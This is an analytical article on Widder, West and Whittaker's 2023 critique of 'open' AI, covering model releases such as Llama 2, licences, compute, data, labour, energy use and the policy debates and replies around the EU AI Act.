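# Widder, West and Whittaker's critique of "open" AI

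## Open source software and AI releases before August 2023

"Open" artificial intelligence is a loose name for AI systems whose makers let outsiders download, inspect or build on some part of them. The name comes from open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Meta released its Llama 2 model in July 2023, while European lawmakers were still deciding how to regulate such releases. The following month, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argued in *Open (For Business)* that the name is misleading when applied to AI. They argued that a few companies still control the chips, data and labour behind a model after its release, and that some of those companies use the language of openness to strengthen their own position. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2024.

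David Gray Widder was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies. Meredith Whittaker worked at the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Signal messaging app. In 2021, West and Whittaker co-wrote a critique of a proposed public research facility for AI in the United States.

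### What a model release contains

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer splits a very large amount of text into word fragments called tokens, has the program predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training, and running the model to get an answer, called inference, only requires calculating with them.

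Training a model costs far more than running it for one person. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model took 2,048 specialised processors (GPUs) about 21 days. A smaller version, with 13 billion weights, runs on a single GPU. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 3.3 million GPU-hours for training the Llama 2 family, or about 378 years on a single GPU. Answering millions of users at once is also expensive, but one person running a downloaded model avoids most of these costs.

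Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular use, at a fraction of the original cost. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) give the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. The same technique can remove a model's safeguards, as the makers of a Llama variant called "badLlama" showed.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker withholds everything else. People who download the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but they don't get the training text, the work that went into filtering it, the human ratings that shaped the model's behavior, or the computers it was trained on. They can't recover the text from the weights either, because training compresses it and discards information. Nobel and colleagues compare the attempt to working out a recipe from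 a baked cake. Programmers work directly on source code, by contrast, so anyone with a copy can continue from where they stopped, as Apple did when it built the foundations of macOS on other people's code. Nobel and colleagues argue that an engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3.

That seems right, though Widder, West and Whittaker overstate how little Meta disclosed. They write that Meta revealed neither the training data nor the architecture of its Llama models. Meta described the architecture of both early models, and for the first LLaMA it also itemised the data: 67% from the web archive Common Crawl, 15% from a cleaned web dataset called C4, and the rest from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the Stack Exchange question sites. Outside developers used that list to publish a recipe for rebuilding the dataset, under the name RedPajama.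 Meta described the Llama 2 data as "a new mix of publicly available online data". It therefore disclosed more about the training data of the model it restricted to researchers than about that of the model it advertised as open source. Even with the complete data, an engineer would still have needed 3.3 million GPU-hours to train the Llama 2 models.

Widder and colleagues describe three benefits that openness can offer. Transparency is the ability to inspect a system's code, documentation and data. Reusability is the technical and legal ability to use them again. Extensibility is the ability to build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning. Systems sold as "open" offer these to very different degrees. Widder and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks and apply it to any system with some claim to it, including systems whose claims they consider close to dishonest, because those claims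 also influence lawmakers. Calling a system open while withholding or restricting important parts of it is known as openwashing.

### Free software and open source

A file's licence, the legal permission that comes with it, also affects what a user may do with it. Software licences became a political cause in the 1980s. Campaigners incorporated the Free Software Foundation in 1985 so that people could use the new personal computers without depending on company-controlled software. By "free" they meant that users should be at liberty to run, study, change and redistribute a program, not that it had to be free of charge. The GPL, the movement's best-known licence, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to release the modified code on the same terms.

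In 1998 another group founded the Open Source Initiative. They wanted much the same software practices but disliked the moral tone of the free software campaign, and they set out to persuade companies on what they called "pragmatic, business-case grounds". The initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that a licence must meet. Among other things it must allow redistribution and modification, give access to source code, and not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. (The initiative published a separate definition of open-source AI only after the 2023 paper, and an open-weight model does not automatically meet it.)

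Supporters of open source software expected three benefits. Free access would let people outside large companies make software. Public code would be safer, because with enough readers someone would spot each flaw. And small firms could compete, because they would not have to rebuild or rent what large ones already had. Two practices made these hopes plausible. Programmers can offer their improvements back to a project, as Intel and AMD do when they maintain the parts of the Linux operating system that support their chips. They can also copy a project whose direction they dislike and develop the copy separately, which is called a fork. The threat of a fork limits what any one company can do with a project it dominates.

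Widder and colleagues accept that open source software delivered much of this, to varying degrees. They object that people carried the expectations over to AI without examining them. In May 2023, for instance, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo announced "an era of LLM [large language model] democratization".

### Linux, Android and MongoDB

Companies had meanwhile learned to profit from open source, and the paper gives several examples. Microsoft at first treated it as an enemy, and in leaked memos from 1998 its executives described it as a threat to revenue. IBM saw an opportunity and pledged to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Wilcox (2000), in *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*, reported that IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced the plan and predicted that Sun, EMC and Microsoft were making the industry's last big bet on proprietary systems. Widder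 and colleagues date the $1 billion to 1999. They may mean an earlier sum, since an IBM vice-president told Wilcox that the company had already invested about that much, but IBM made the well-known pledge in December 2000, for the following year.

IBM sold hardware, services and business software that could run on Linux, so a free operating system hurt it less than it hurt rivals who charged for theirs. The case is good evidence that a company may fund open source to weaken competitors, but weak evidence that this harms anyone else. IBM never owned Linux, and any start-up could take all the code and fork it if IBM's influence became a nuisance. Someone who downloads a model without its training data would find it much harder to break away from the model's developer.

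Google's Android comes closer to what Widder, West and Whittaker fear. Google bought Android in 2005 and released the phone operating system as open source in 2007. Developers wrote applications for it, which drew in customers, who drew in more developers. In 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Google and Apple effectively had a duopoly in mobile systems. As Widder and colleagues summarise its findings, the open licence had encouraged competition among applications but had not made it easier to enter the market for operating systems, and users still found it hard to switch. The European Commission fined Google about $4.3 billion over its Android practices, and Google appealed. Android shows that a company can release its code openly and still dominate a market. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how hard it is to switch models, which Android's history cannot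 settle. A phone owner who switches loses applications and habits, whereas a business that has built a service on one downloadable model can often replace it with another after some testing and renewed fine-tuning.

The last case involves Amazon and MongoDB, a company whose database was open source. MongoDB's chief executive had complained that cloud providers captured the value of open source and gave nothing back. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a paid service compatible with MongoDB's product. Silicon UK noted that the launch came three months after MongoDB changed its licence to stop cloud companies from selling the database as a service unless they published their service's source code or bought a commercial licence. Widder and colleagues say in one place that Amazon implemented its own version and in another that it forked the project. Forking would mean copying the database's code,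 but Amazon's launch announcement, *Fully managed MongoDB compatible database service*, describes emulating the responses of the 2017 version of MongoDB's interface, which was still under a permissive licence.

Amazon could profit from the popularity of MongoDB's product by imitating it, because Amazon already had the data centres and the customers. A cloud company doesn't need to imitate an open-weight model, since it can host the weights and charge for access where the licence permits. But MongoDB was a smaller firm losing business to a much larger company, whereas the best-known model release of 2023 came from a large technology company that used the licence to protect itself against its largest rivals.

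The authors chose all these examples because a company gained. The examples show that such gains are possible, but not how common they are or how often an incumbent lost its market to open source. The authors say they are not arguing against open source. They also discuss PyTorch, Meta's widely used toolkit for building AI, which is more relevant to their argument about AI.

### LLaMA, GPT-4 and the EU AI Act

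Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company offered the model under a noncommercial licence and said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. About a week later, somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, making them available to anyone. Fortune (2023) reported in March that the leak had intensified the debate between supporters of open and closed AI research, and that Meta intended to keep sharing its models. Academics soon built on LLaMA. A Stanford team fine-tuned it into Alpaca, which could run on a laptop. The team took its public chatbot offline within days because of the running cost and the model's false answers.

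On 18 July Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2, calling it "the next generation of our open source large language model". This time the company made the weights and starting code free for research and business use. It named Microsoft as its preferred partner, and customers could also get the model through Amazon's cloud.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* was more restrictive than the announcement suggested. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the release date needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Fortune (2023) observed in July that the odd number seemed to rule out several competitors, including Snapchat. The count applied only at the release date, so a start-up that later passed the threshold would not have needed permission. The agreement also forbade everyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other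 large language model, and an attached policy barred whole fields of use, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure.

The Open Source Initiative objected within two days in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accusing Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The license's restrictions on large companies and on fields of use broke two conditions of the Open Source Definition. The initiative disputed Meta's right to call the release open source, but not its right to hold off competitors. Meta kept the label for later versions, and the initiative repeated its complaint.

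The dispute over Llama 2 was about licence terms, and Meta could have ended it by rewriting a few clauses. Nobel and colleagues argue that new wording would fix most of the ways a later model, Llama 3.2, departs from the definition, but would not supply the missing training data, which outsiders need to retrain the model. Even with a flawless licence, Llama 2's users would have been just as dependent on Meta for the next version, and the 2023 paper is mostly about that kind of dependence.

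OpenAI had been moving in the opposite direction from Meta. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that encouraged staff to publish their work and promised to share its patents. Even then, Widder and colleagues point out, it promised neither open data nor access to its computing resources. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Researchers at Brown University replicated the model and published theirs in August, and OpenAI released its own in November. By then it had also set up a company with capped returns for investors and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The paper says OpenAI had effectively become a division of Microsoft, which goes too far, since it remained a separate company. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the new model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing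 competition as well as safety. Widder and colleagues take the mention of competition as a clear sign of how far OpenAI had moved from its founding aim of building value for everyone rather than for shareholders.

Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which would require measures such as risk assessment and documentation for some AI systems. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for training AI, led an open letter warning that the draft would stifle open source developers. According to Widder and colleagues, industry lobbied most actively. Google told the European Commission that the Act would have "a chilling effect on open collaboration". The chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, argued that the law should not apply to open source AI, and a trade group representing Cisco, IBM and Oracle made a similar case.

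Widder, West and Whittaker say they were prompted to write because large technology companies were among those pressing regulators hardest to leave open AI alone. This was strange if open AI really threatened those companies. It was reasonable to suspect that it did not, though lobbying alone could not confirm this. IBM had backed Linux for selfish reasons, and many other people got a free operating system as a result.

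## The 2023 paper's argument about compute, data and labour

### Transparency, reusability and extensibility

Widder and colleagues begin by accepting that the most open AI systems offer outsiders real transparency, reusability and extensibility. But they argue that each is worth less in AI than in ordinary software.

A programmer can usually work out what a program will do with a given input by reading its source code, but nobody can do that by reading a language model's several billion weights. The code that runs the model reveals little about its behaviour either, so an auditor has to test the model. Openness helps with testing because an auditor who has the weights can run any test without the developer's permission. An auditor who has the training data can also search it for private or copyrighted text.

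Reusing an open model costs more than reusing ordinary software, because somebody has to pay for the chips that run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated the cost for large open-weight models. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers, even with the weights rounded to a lower precision. The chips for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, cost $256,000. But DeepSeek also released small models that imitate a larger one, and the version with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. A user without chips could pay DeepSeek $1.10 per million tokens of output from v3, when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4. The cost is high for users who want to run the largest models on their own premises, but much lower for most others.

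People who extend a model inherit most of its developer's choices, including which texts and languages went into the training data and what was filtered out. Widder and colleagues call such decisions "editorial". They are right that a little fine-tuning will hardly teach a model a language missing from that data. Fine-tuning can reverse other decisions, though, as the makers of badLlama showed when they removed Meta's safeguards.

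### Llama 2 and GPT-Neo

To compare releases, the paper borrows a scale from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: outsiders get nothing, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
2. Staged: the developer releases the system gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
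3. Hosted: people use the model through the developer's own interface, as with Midjourney.
4. API: outside programs send queries to the developer's servers, as with GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: people can take the model away, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: people can download every component.

Solaiman also sorts the components into three overlapping groups: the model itself, those that help outsiders assess risks (including the training data and test results), and those that help outsiders rebuild the model (including the training code and settings).

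GPT-Neo, a language model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is one of Solaiman's examples of a fully open system. Llama 2, which came out after Solaiman's paper, fits the downloadable level.

| Component | Llama 2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to download | Free to download |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on large companies and some uses | The MIT licence, which the Open Source Initiative recognises |
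| Training data | Public online data that Meta did not itemise | The Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI built and published |
| Training process | A technical paper on the architecture and method | Code and detailed information on training and configuration |

GPT-Neo is more open than Llama 2 but far smaller, with at most 2.7 billion weights against Llama 2's 70 billion. A developer who wanted the more capable model in 2023 therefore had good reason to choose Llama 2. Solaiman had already noticed that language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

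Solaiman counts BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights from the research collaboration BigScience, as fully open. Yet Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the project could distribute only 223 of its 498 training datasets. BLOOM's licence also restricts some uses, which the Open Source Definition forbids. Solaiman asks only for a basic level of access and documentation across the components, so a model can count as fully open even if some parts are missing.

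### Frameworks and compute

Widder and colleagues list five ingredients of a large AI system: development frameworks, compute, data, labour and trained models. For each, they consider what a developer can give away and what remains scarce.

A framework is ready-made code for building and training models. The two main ones in 2023 were Google's TensorFlow, published in 2015, and Meta's PyTorch, published in 2017. Both are open source in the ordinary sense, so anyone may use, copy and change them, but their makers still influence how they develop. PyTorch had moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but Meta still helped to fund it and employed three of its four lead contributors. The fourth was a former Meta employee. Google designed TensorFlow to work easily with its own AI chips, which it rents out through its cloud business.

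Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, distinguish access rights, the freedom to use a technology, from control rights, the power to steer it. A company can grant access while keeping control. On a 2023 earnings call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why this suited Meta. PyTorch had become the industry standard, so outside developers' work tended to fit Meta's systems and was easier to build into its products. He called this "very valuable for us".

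I would be surprising if Meta were the only beneficiary, and it wasn't.

 OpenAI's GPT models also work within PyTorch, so one of Meta's main rivals was using a tool that Meta had paid to build.

Compute is different because a developer cannot publish chips the way it can publish weights. Most training code uses CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming system, which supports only Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI released an open source alternative, Triton, but in 2023 it also worked only on Nvidia's chips. Developers depended heavily on Nvidia, but not entirely. *OLMo* (2024), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, gives energy figures for training a 7-billion-weight model once on Nvidia's chips and once on AMD's.

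Developers who can't buy chips can rent them, often from large technology companies. The makers of Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained their models on Amazon's cloud. EleutherAI relied on donations and sponsors, including a Google programme and the cloud company CoreWeave. BigScience trained BLOOM without a commercial cloud by winning a public grant to use Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. Widder and colleagues call Jean Zay the "scant exception that proves the rule", but it seems more important than that, since it shows that a government can supply the compute if it is willing to pay.

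### Data and the people who prepare it

Data is easier to give away than compute. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a regularly updated collection of web pages, and the Pile combines 22 smaller collections, including Wikipedia and YouTube subtitles. Storage is a minor obstacle because the Pile, which Solaiman and colleagues put at 1,346 gigabytes, fits on an ordinary hard drive. The labour needed to turn raw text into a good training set is scarcer.

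BLOOM is an example of how much work preparing training data can take. Its 498 datasets covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Most of the sources contained some spam or other material that was not natural language, so the team devised measures to identify text written by people for people. Team members went through the sources one by one to choose which measures to use, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. More than 1,200 people registered for the project. The team had to withhold 275 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the data's custodians, though researchers could ask for access.

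Publishing data can also disadvantage the people who produced it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, argues that many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open source technology, so giving away their data would expose them to a new form of colonisation. It wrote a licence that keeps the data under Māori guardianship. The paper's complaint in most other examples is that openness achieves too little, but in this case more openness could shift value towards large companies.

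The labour behind a model includes labelling data, rating the model's answers, moderating content and engineering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Other workers label offensive or dangerous text so that a system can learn to filter it. OpenAI hired people in Kenya for this work through the outsourcing firm Sama. They repeatedly read disturbing material for reportedly less than $2 an hour, and later petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate their conditions. Workers who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard reported minimal training and frantic deadlines.

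Developers could publish the ratings, the instructions to workers and the rates of pay, but they seldom do. Widder and colleagues point out that critics rarely treat this as a lack of openness. The complaint is fair, but bad working conditions are a reason to object to a model whether or not its maker releases it. The total wage bill has more bearing on who can compete, and Widder and colleagues say too little about the engineers' part of it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research and development staff, counting their shares in the company, accounted for 29–49% of the development costs of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4.

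### Trained models and free labour

A company can share a finished model at little extra cost. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the first LLaMA models used 2,048 chips for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. Someone who fine-tunes LLaMA avoids that expense but doesn't gain the means to train a successor. Widder and colleagues compare the size of training datasets to show how far outsiders lagged. They put the largest open models at around 1 trillion tokens and Google's PaLM 2 at a reported 3.6 trillion. The gap was narrower than they suggest, since Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion.

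Most work on open AI in 2023 was fine-tuning models that a few well-funded developers had trained. Widder and colleagues describe this as free product development for those companies. They quote a leaked memo in which a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Outsiders were building on Meta's architecture, so Meta could put their improvements directly into its products.

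This is plausible, but only if outsiders publish their improvements and Meta finds them useful. A business that fine-tunes a model for its own customers and keeps the result private gives Meta very little. Rivals can use published improvements too, although Meta may find it easier to adopt work that already fits its systems. Neither the memo nor Zuckerberg's remarks include an estimate of what the outside work is worth. The phrase "free labor" also leaves out that the outsiders received a model few of them could have afforded to train. Smaller companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI also profited by selling technical support and custom training around open models.

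### The energy used by BLOOMz-7B

Widder and colleagues say running a model for the public can take far more compute than training it. Their 2023 evidence was thin and included what they called an "armchair estimate" that ChatGPT used more compute each week than training its underlying model had taken. The *Nature* version instead gives energy figures of 51,686 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for training, 7,571 kWh for fine-tuning and 0.0001 kWh for each query.

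In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) calculated the energy use of BLOOMz-7B, a 7-billion-weight member of the BLOOM family that its makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The original training used 51,686 kWh and fine-tuning used 7,571 kWh, about 15% as much, for a total of 59,257 kWh. At 0.0001 kWh per query, inference exceeds that total after about 593 million queries.

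A service with 10 million queries a day would pass that point in about two months, while an office with 1,000 a day would need more than 1,600 years. Inference therefore uses a lot of energy for a company with a mass audience but very little for many small users. Releasing the model also spreads the energy used in training across more users. By November 2023 Hugging Face had recorded 606,096 downloads of BLOOMz-7B, or about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of training and fine-tuning energy per download.

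The 593 million figure doesn't apply to a modern chatbot. Luccioni and colleagues ran their queries one at a time, and the average answer was only about 1 to 14 tokens long, depending on the task and model. Commercial services save energy by processing many queries together, but they use more because their answers are usually much longer. The fine-tuning figure is also an estimate, and probably a high one, because it assumes the chips ran at full power throughout.

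The 15% figure is not a general rule. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the version with 32 billion weights, the final training that produced an instruction-following model used about 0.4% as much energy as training the shared base model. For a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, the figure was 6.5%. (The base already included some fine-tuning, so the comparison with BLOOMz is rough.) They also found that 82% of the computing time, excluding data generation, went on experiments and failed runs. A newcomer would have to pay for many of these too, and the energy figure for one successful run does not include them.

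Energy is a poor guide to who can afford to take part. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for training and fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B would have cost about $6,000, which many small organisations could afford. Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2–6% of the development cost of their four large models, and most of the rest went on hardware and staff. They estimate that GPT-4's final training run used about $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The energy figures do support the paper's account of how costs arise. Releasing a model spares others the cost of training it, but the cost of running it still grows with the number of users.

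### Whether openness increases concentration

Building a large model and serving it to the public takes compute, data and labour, and a release supplies only some of what a competitor needs. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness is necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient. It follows directly from these requirements that openness is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary needs a further assumption, since many developers could in principle compete while all keeping their models closed. The conclusion also matters less to people who want to use AI than to people who want to build it. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines needs the weights and some chips, but not a training cluster.

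Widder and colleagues also make the stronger claim that open AI could concentrate the industry further if nobody limits the power of large technology companies. They cite the Linux, Android and MongoDB cases, Zuckerberg's remarks, the leaked memo and the companies' lobbying. This is reasonable evidence that companies expected to profit from openness and sometimes did. But the paper has no dataset linking releases to market shares, and it does not compare what happened with a world in which Meta and others kept their models closed.

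The missing comparison is a serious gap, because a company can gain from a release while its market becomes less concentrated. Suppose one company has 80% of the customers for language models and a second has 20%. If the second publishes its model and its share rises to 40%, the market is more evenly divided. But the same release might also send more business to the largest cloud companies, making the market for computing more concentrated. Company statements can't show which effect is larger.

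Widder and colleagues say they take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad, but they warn at the end of the paper that pinning hopes on open source AI in isolation "in many respects could make things far worse". These positions are consistent. However, the warning needs evidence that openness does harm, and their account of compute, data and labour shows only that openness isn't enough.

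## Policy claims, replies and the Nature article, 2023 to 2024

The last part of the 2023 paper answers four claims that companies, campaigners and politicians were making to lawmakers. Supporters of open AI said it makes AI safer, reduces concentration and speeds up innovation. Opponents said it gives anyone access to dangerous tools. Widder and colleagues accept part of each claim, and some of their answers are much better than others.

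### Safety through scrutiny

In April 2023, the dataset nonprofit LAION argued in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that openness makes AI safer, because when developers publish their data, models and methods, researchers and authorities can audit a system, identify its risks and prepare countermeasures. Widder and colleagues agree in general, but point out that somebody still has to do the auditing.

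Their example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that could expose passwords and other private information. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, and two-thirds of the world's websites relied on it. Yet the project ran on about $2,000 a year in donations, and the bug went unnoticed partly because nobody was paying for audits. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others then gave $300,000 each to maintain the code. Auditing a language model takes more work, because reading the code is not enough.

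Heartbleed is good evidence that public code can go unread, but it doesn't show how open software compares with closed software, where a similar bug could survive just as long with fewer people able to look for it. LAION used Linux as its example when it repeated the argument in *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). But companies such as Intel and AMD maintain parts of Linux, so both examples fit the view that scrutiny depends on who pays for it.

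Widder and colleagues also found LAION's opposition to the draft AI Act confusing, because the Act would have required risk assessments and documentation, which are almost exactly what an auditor of an open system needs. LAION partly answered this in its letter, which points out that strangers can modify a released model without any relationship to its developer. A volunteer group could therefore publish everything it has and still be unable to assess every later use.

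LAION also asked for less than the paper implies. It welcomed regulation, wanted rules in proportion to risk, and sought exemptions "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed models sold as a service. It described open-source releases as including the data and training code, which Meta did not publish for Llama 2. In a coalition letter published by Open Future (2023), LAION, GitHub, Hugging Face and others defended an earlier exemption that would still have held commercial and high-risk systems to the relevant requirements.

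### The danger of misuse

OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He argued that models were becoming more potent and that at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with them. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. They reported that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked what risk assessments Meta had done and why it had not offered researchers access through its own servers instead.

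The senators also wrote that open source AI could help keep a few corporations from dominating the field. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, nevertheless accused them of a "politics of intimidation" in comments republished in the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Widder and colleagues consider the fear of misuse justified, since fine-tuning a released model is cheap and fairly easy. But they say nobody had explained why an open model is more dangerous than a similar one rented from Microsoft or Google. This is the paper's weakest answer, because Blumenthal and Hawley had explained it in the letter that the paper quotes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it and respond to abuse, whereas a released model stays available to criminals permanently.

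A better, related question to the one they asked is how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They examined several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was insufficient to estimate it. Their finding justified asking for better evidence before restricting releases, but it did not show that releases were safe.

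GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld for much of 2019, was an early test. By June a student, Connor Leahy, had replicated it. He decided not to publish, hoping to establish safety norms before somebody built something dangerous. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. That counts against the original alarm, but GPT-2 was too weak for this to be much evidence about its successors.

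In May 2023 OpenAI opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for existing models but supported regulating much more capable ones. Widder and colleagues read this as an attempt to protect the company's lead. Regulation of those models would also have applied to OpenAI's own next models, although a rich company could have complied more easily than a small one. OpenAI's warnings could also be correct even if they were self-interested.

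They also reply, without appealing to motives, that even if open models are riskier, a concentrated market has its own dangers, because a few companies competing fiercely may release products before testing them properly. This is plausible, but having more developers of open models could also add to the competition, and they don't consider this in the paper.

### Concentration and licensing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to Congress that developers of powerful AI should need a government licence. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers could ignore the requirement, and that falling costs would soon put any given level of capability within reach of too many people to police. They also argued that licensing would leave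 more applications dependent on the same few models, so that a security flaw in one model could affect thousands of products, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's system might be rejected everywhere.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, cost less than $1 million. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the Amazon prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore holds only at prices near the bottom of the range, though bulk buyers usually pay less. It also leaves out staff, data preparation and failed runs.

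Widder and colleagues reply that dependence on a few models already exists and that a handful of popular open models would reproduce it. The second point is good, but the first doesn't answer Kapoor and Narayanan, who had themselves written that thousands of applications ran on GPT-3.5 and were arguing that licensing would make an existing problem worse.

LAION made a related argument that small businesses could build on open models instead of relying on large firms for essential technology. Widder, West and Whittaker answer that fine-tuned products are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", since large companies design the underlying models and usually own the computers that run them. The image exaggerates how dependent these products are. A firm with a downloaded model still depends on somebody else for the next version, but it can keep the version it has and move it to a cheaper host, whereas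 a firm that uses OpenAI's servers can lose access or face a higher price at short notice.

The computer scientist Zeerak Talat raised a more serious problem in a reply to LAION's letter, and the paper adopts the argument. An exemption meant to help small developers could hurt them by moving legal duties from the company that trained a model to the company that adapts it. Suppose Meta releases a model and a ten-person firm fine-tunes it to screen job applicants. If Meta is exempt, the firm may have to account for a system whose training data it has never seen. A later letter about the AI Act, the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), also describes the exemption as shifting compliance to whoever deploys or builds on the open system.

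Talat's objection is strong against a blanket exemption, but lawmakers can avoid the problem by exempting volunteers from duties that still apply to large companies.

### Innovation

Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*, predicted that open models would "wrest power from the large tech corporations". They wrote that developers could now customise a model in a few hours on a mid-priced laptop, whereas training a new one took tens of thousands of machines. They expected that governments would no longer be able to control research and could only regulate how people use AI or reward useful applications.

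Widder and colleagues accept the claim about cheap customisation but object that this is a narrow idea of innovation, because the same companies still profit and the same people are still exposed to harm. This objection somewhat changes the subject, since a programmer who adapts LAION's or Meta's work into a new tool has made something new regardless of who owns the data centre.

Widder, West and Whittaker have a stronger case when they doubt that power would shift. Schneier and Waldo list several new open models and say that most of them build on LLaMA. They also concede that open source "isn't very good at original innovations". They thought it was too late for large companies to pull their models back. That was true of weights people had already downloaded, but a company can decline to release its next model.

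The paper's best point about innovation is its objection to a proposal on competition law. Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland wanted antitrust authorities to let "open source and open access" developers share costs, marketing networks and technical knowledge. Widder and colleagues point out that "open access" could cover any model offered through an API, including most closed ones. Under such a loose definition, the proposal would have let the largest companies cooperate with each other.

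### Replies to the paper

The European think tank Open Future responded within a month with *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), in which Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller agreed that openness can challenge or strengthen concentrated power. They wanted the European Union to fund public computing for open source research, because the legal freedom to run code is of little use to people who can't afford the chips. They also proposed data commons, which are shared collections with rules that protect contributors and require those who profit to give something back. They insisted that any alternative to the large companies' AI must still be open.

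This goes further than Widder, West and Whittaker, who call for alternatives to corporate infrastructure but say little about how to build them. LAION had also asked for public supercomputers in the letter the paper criticises, so the two sides disagreed less about compute than the paper suggests. Public funding would help most if it paid for machines under public control, such as the French supercomputer that trained BLOOM, because renting capacity from Amazon or Microsoft would also add to their revenue.

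Open Future later invited Widder, West and Whittaker to a community call. Its account of the call, *AI and the Commons* (2024), records agreement that openness no longer works as a universal remedy, but again concludes that openness is worth preserving.

Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the Open Source Initiative, was more critical. In *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence*, she argued that the paper plays down the value of transparency and blames openness for a political problem. She wrote that open source communities have always built on each other's work, and that the problem is that very rich companies don't share what they gain from it. She compared openwashing to greenwashing in the fashion industry, where the remedy is to regulate marketing. She also asked what standard people would use to judge whether a system is safe and representative if they gave up on openness.

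Lund is right that the paper offers no replacement standard. But Widder, West and Whittaker call openness necessary for a level playing field and say it makes valuable audits possible, and they never propose abandoning it. They would probably also agree that the problem is political, since their whole argument is about who owns the resources.

Luis Villa, a lawyer who specialises in open source, also reviewed the paper. Open Future quotes his statement that open "is not a magic bullet to the heart of power". The paper's acknowledgements thank both Villa and Talat for feedback, so neither was fully independent of it.

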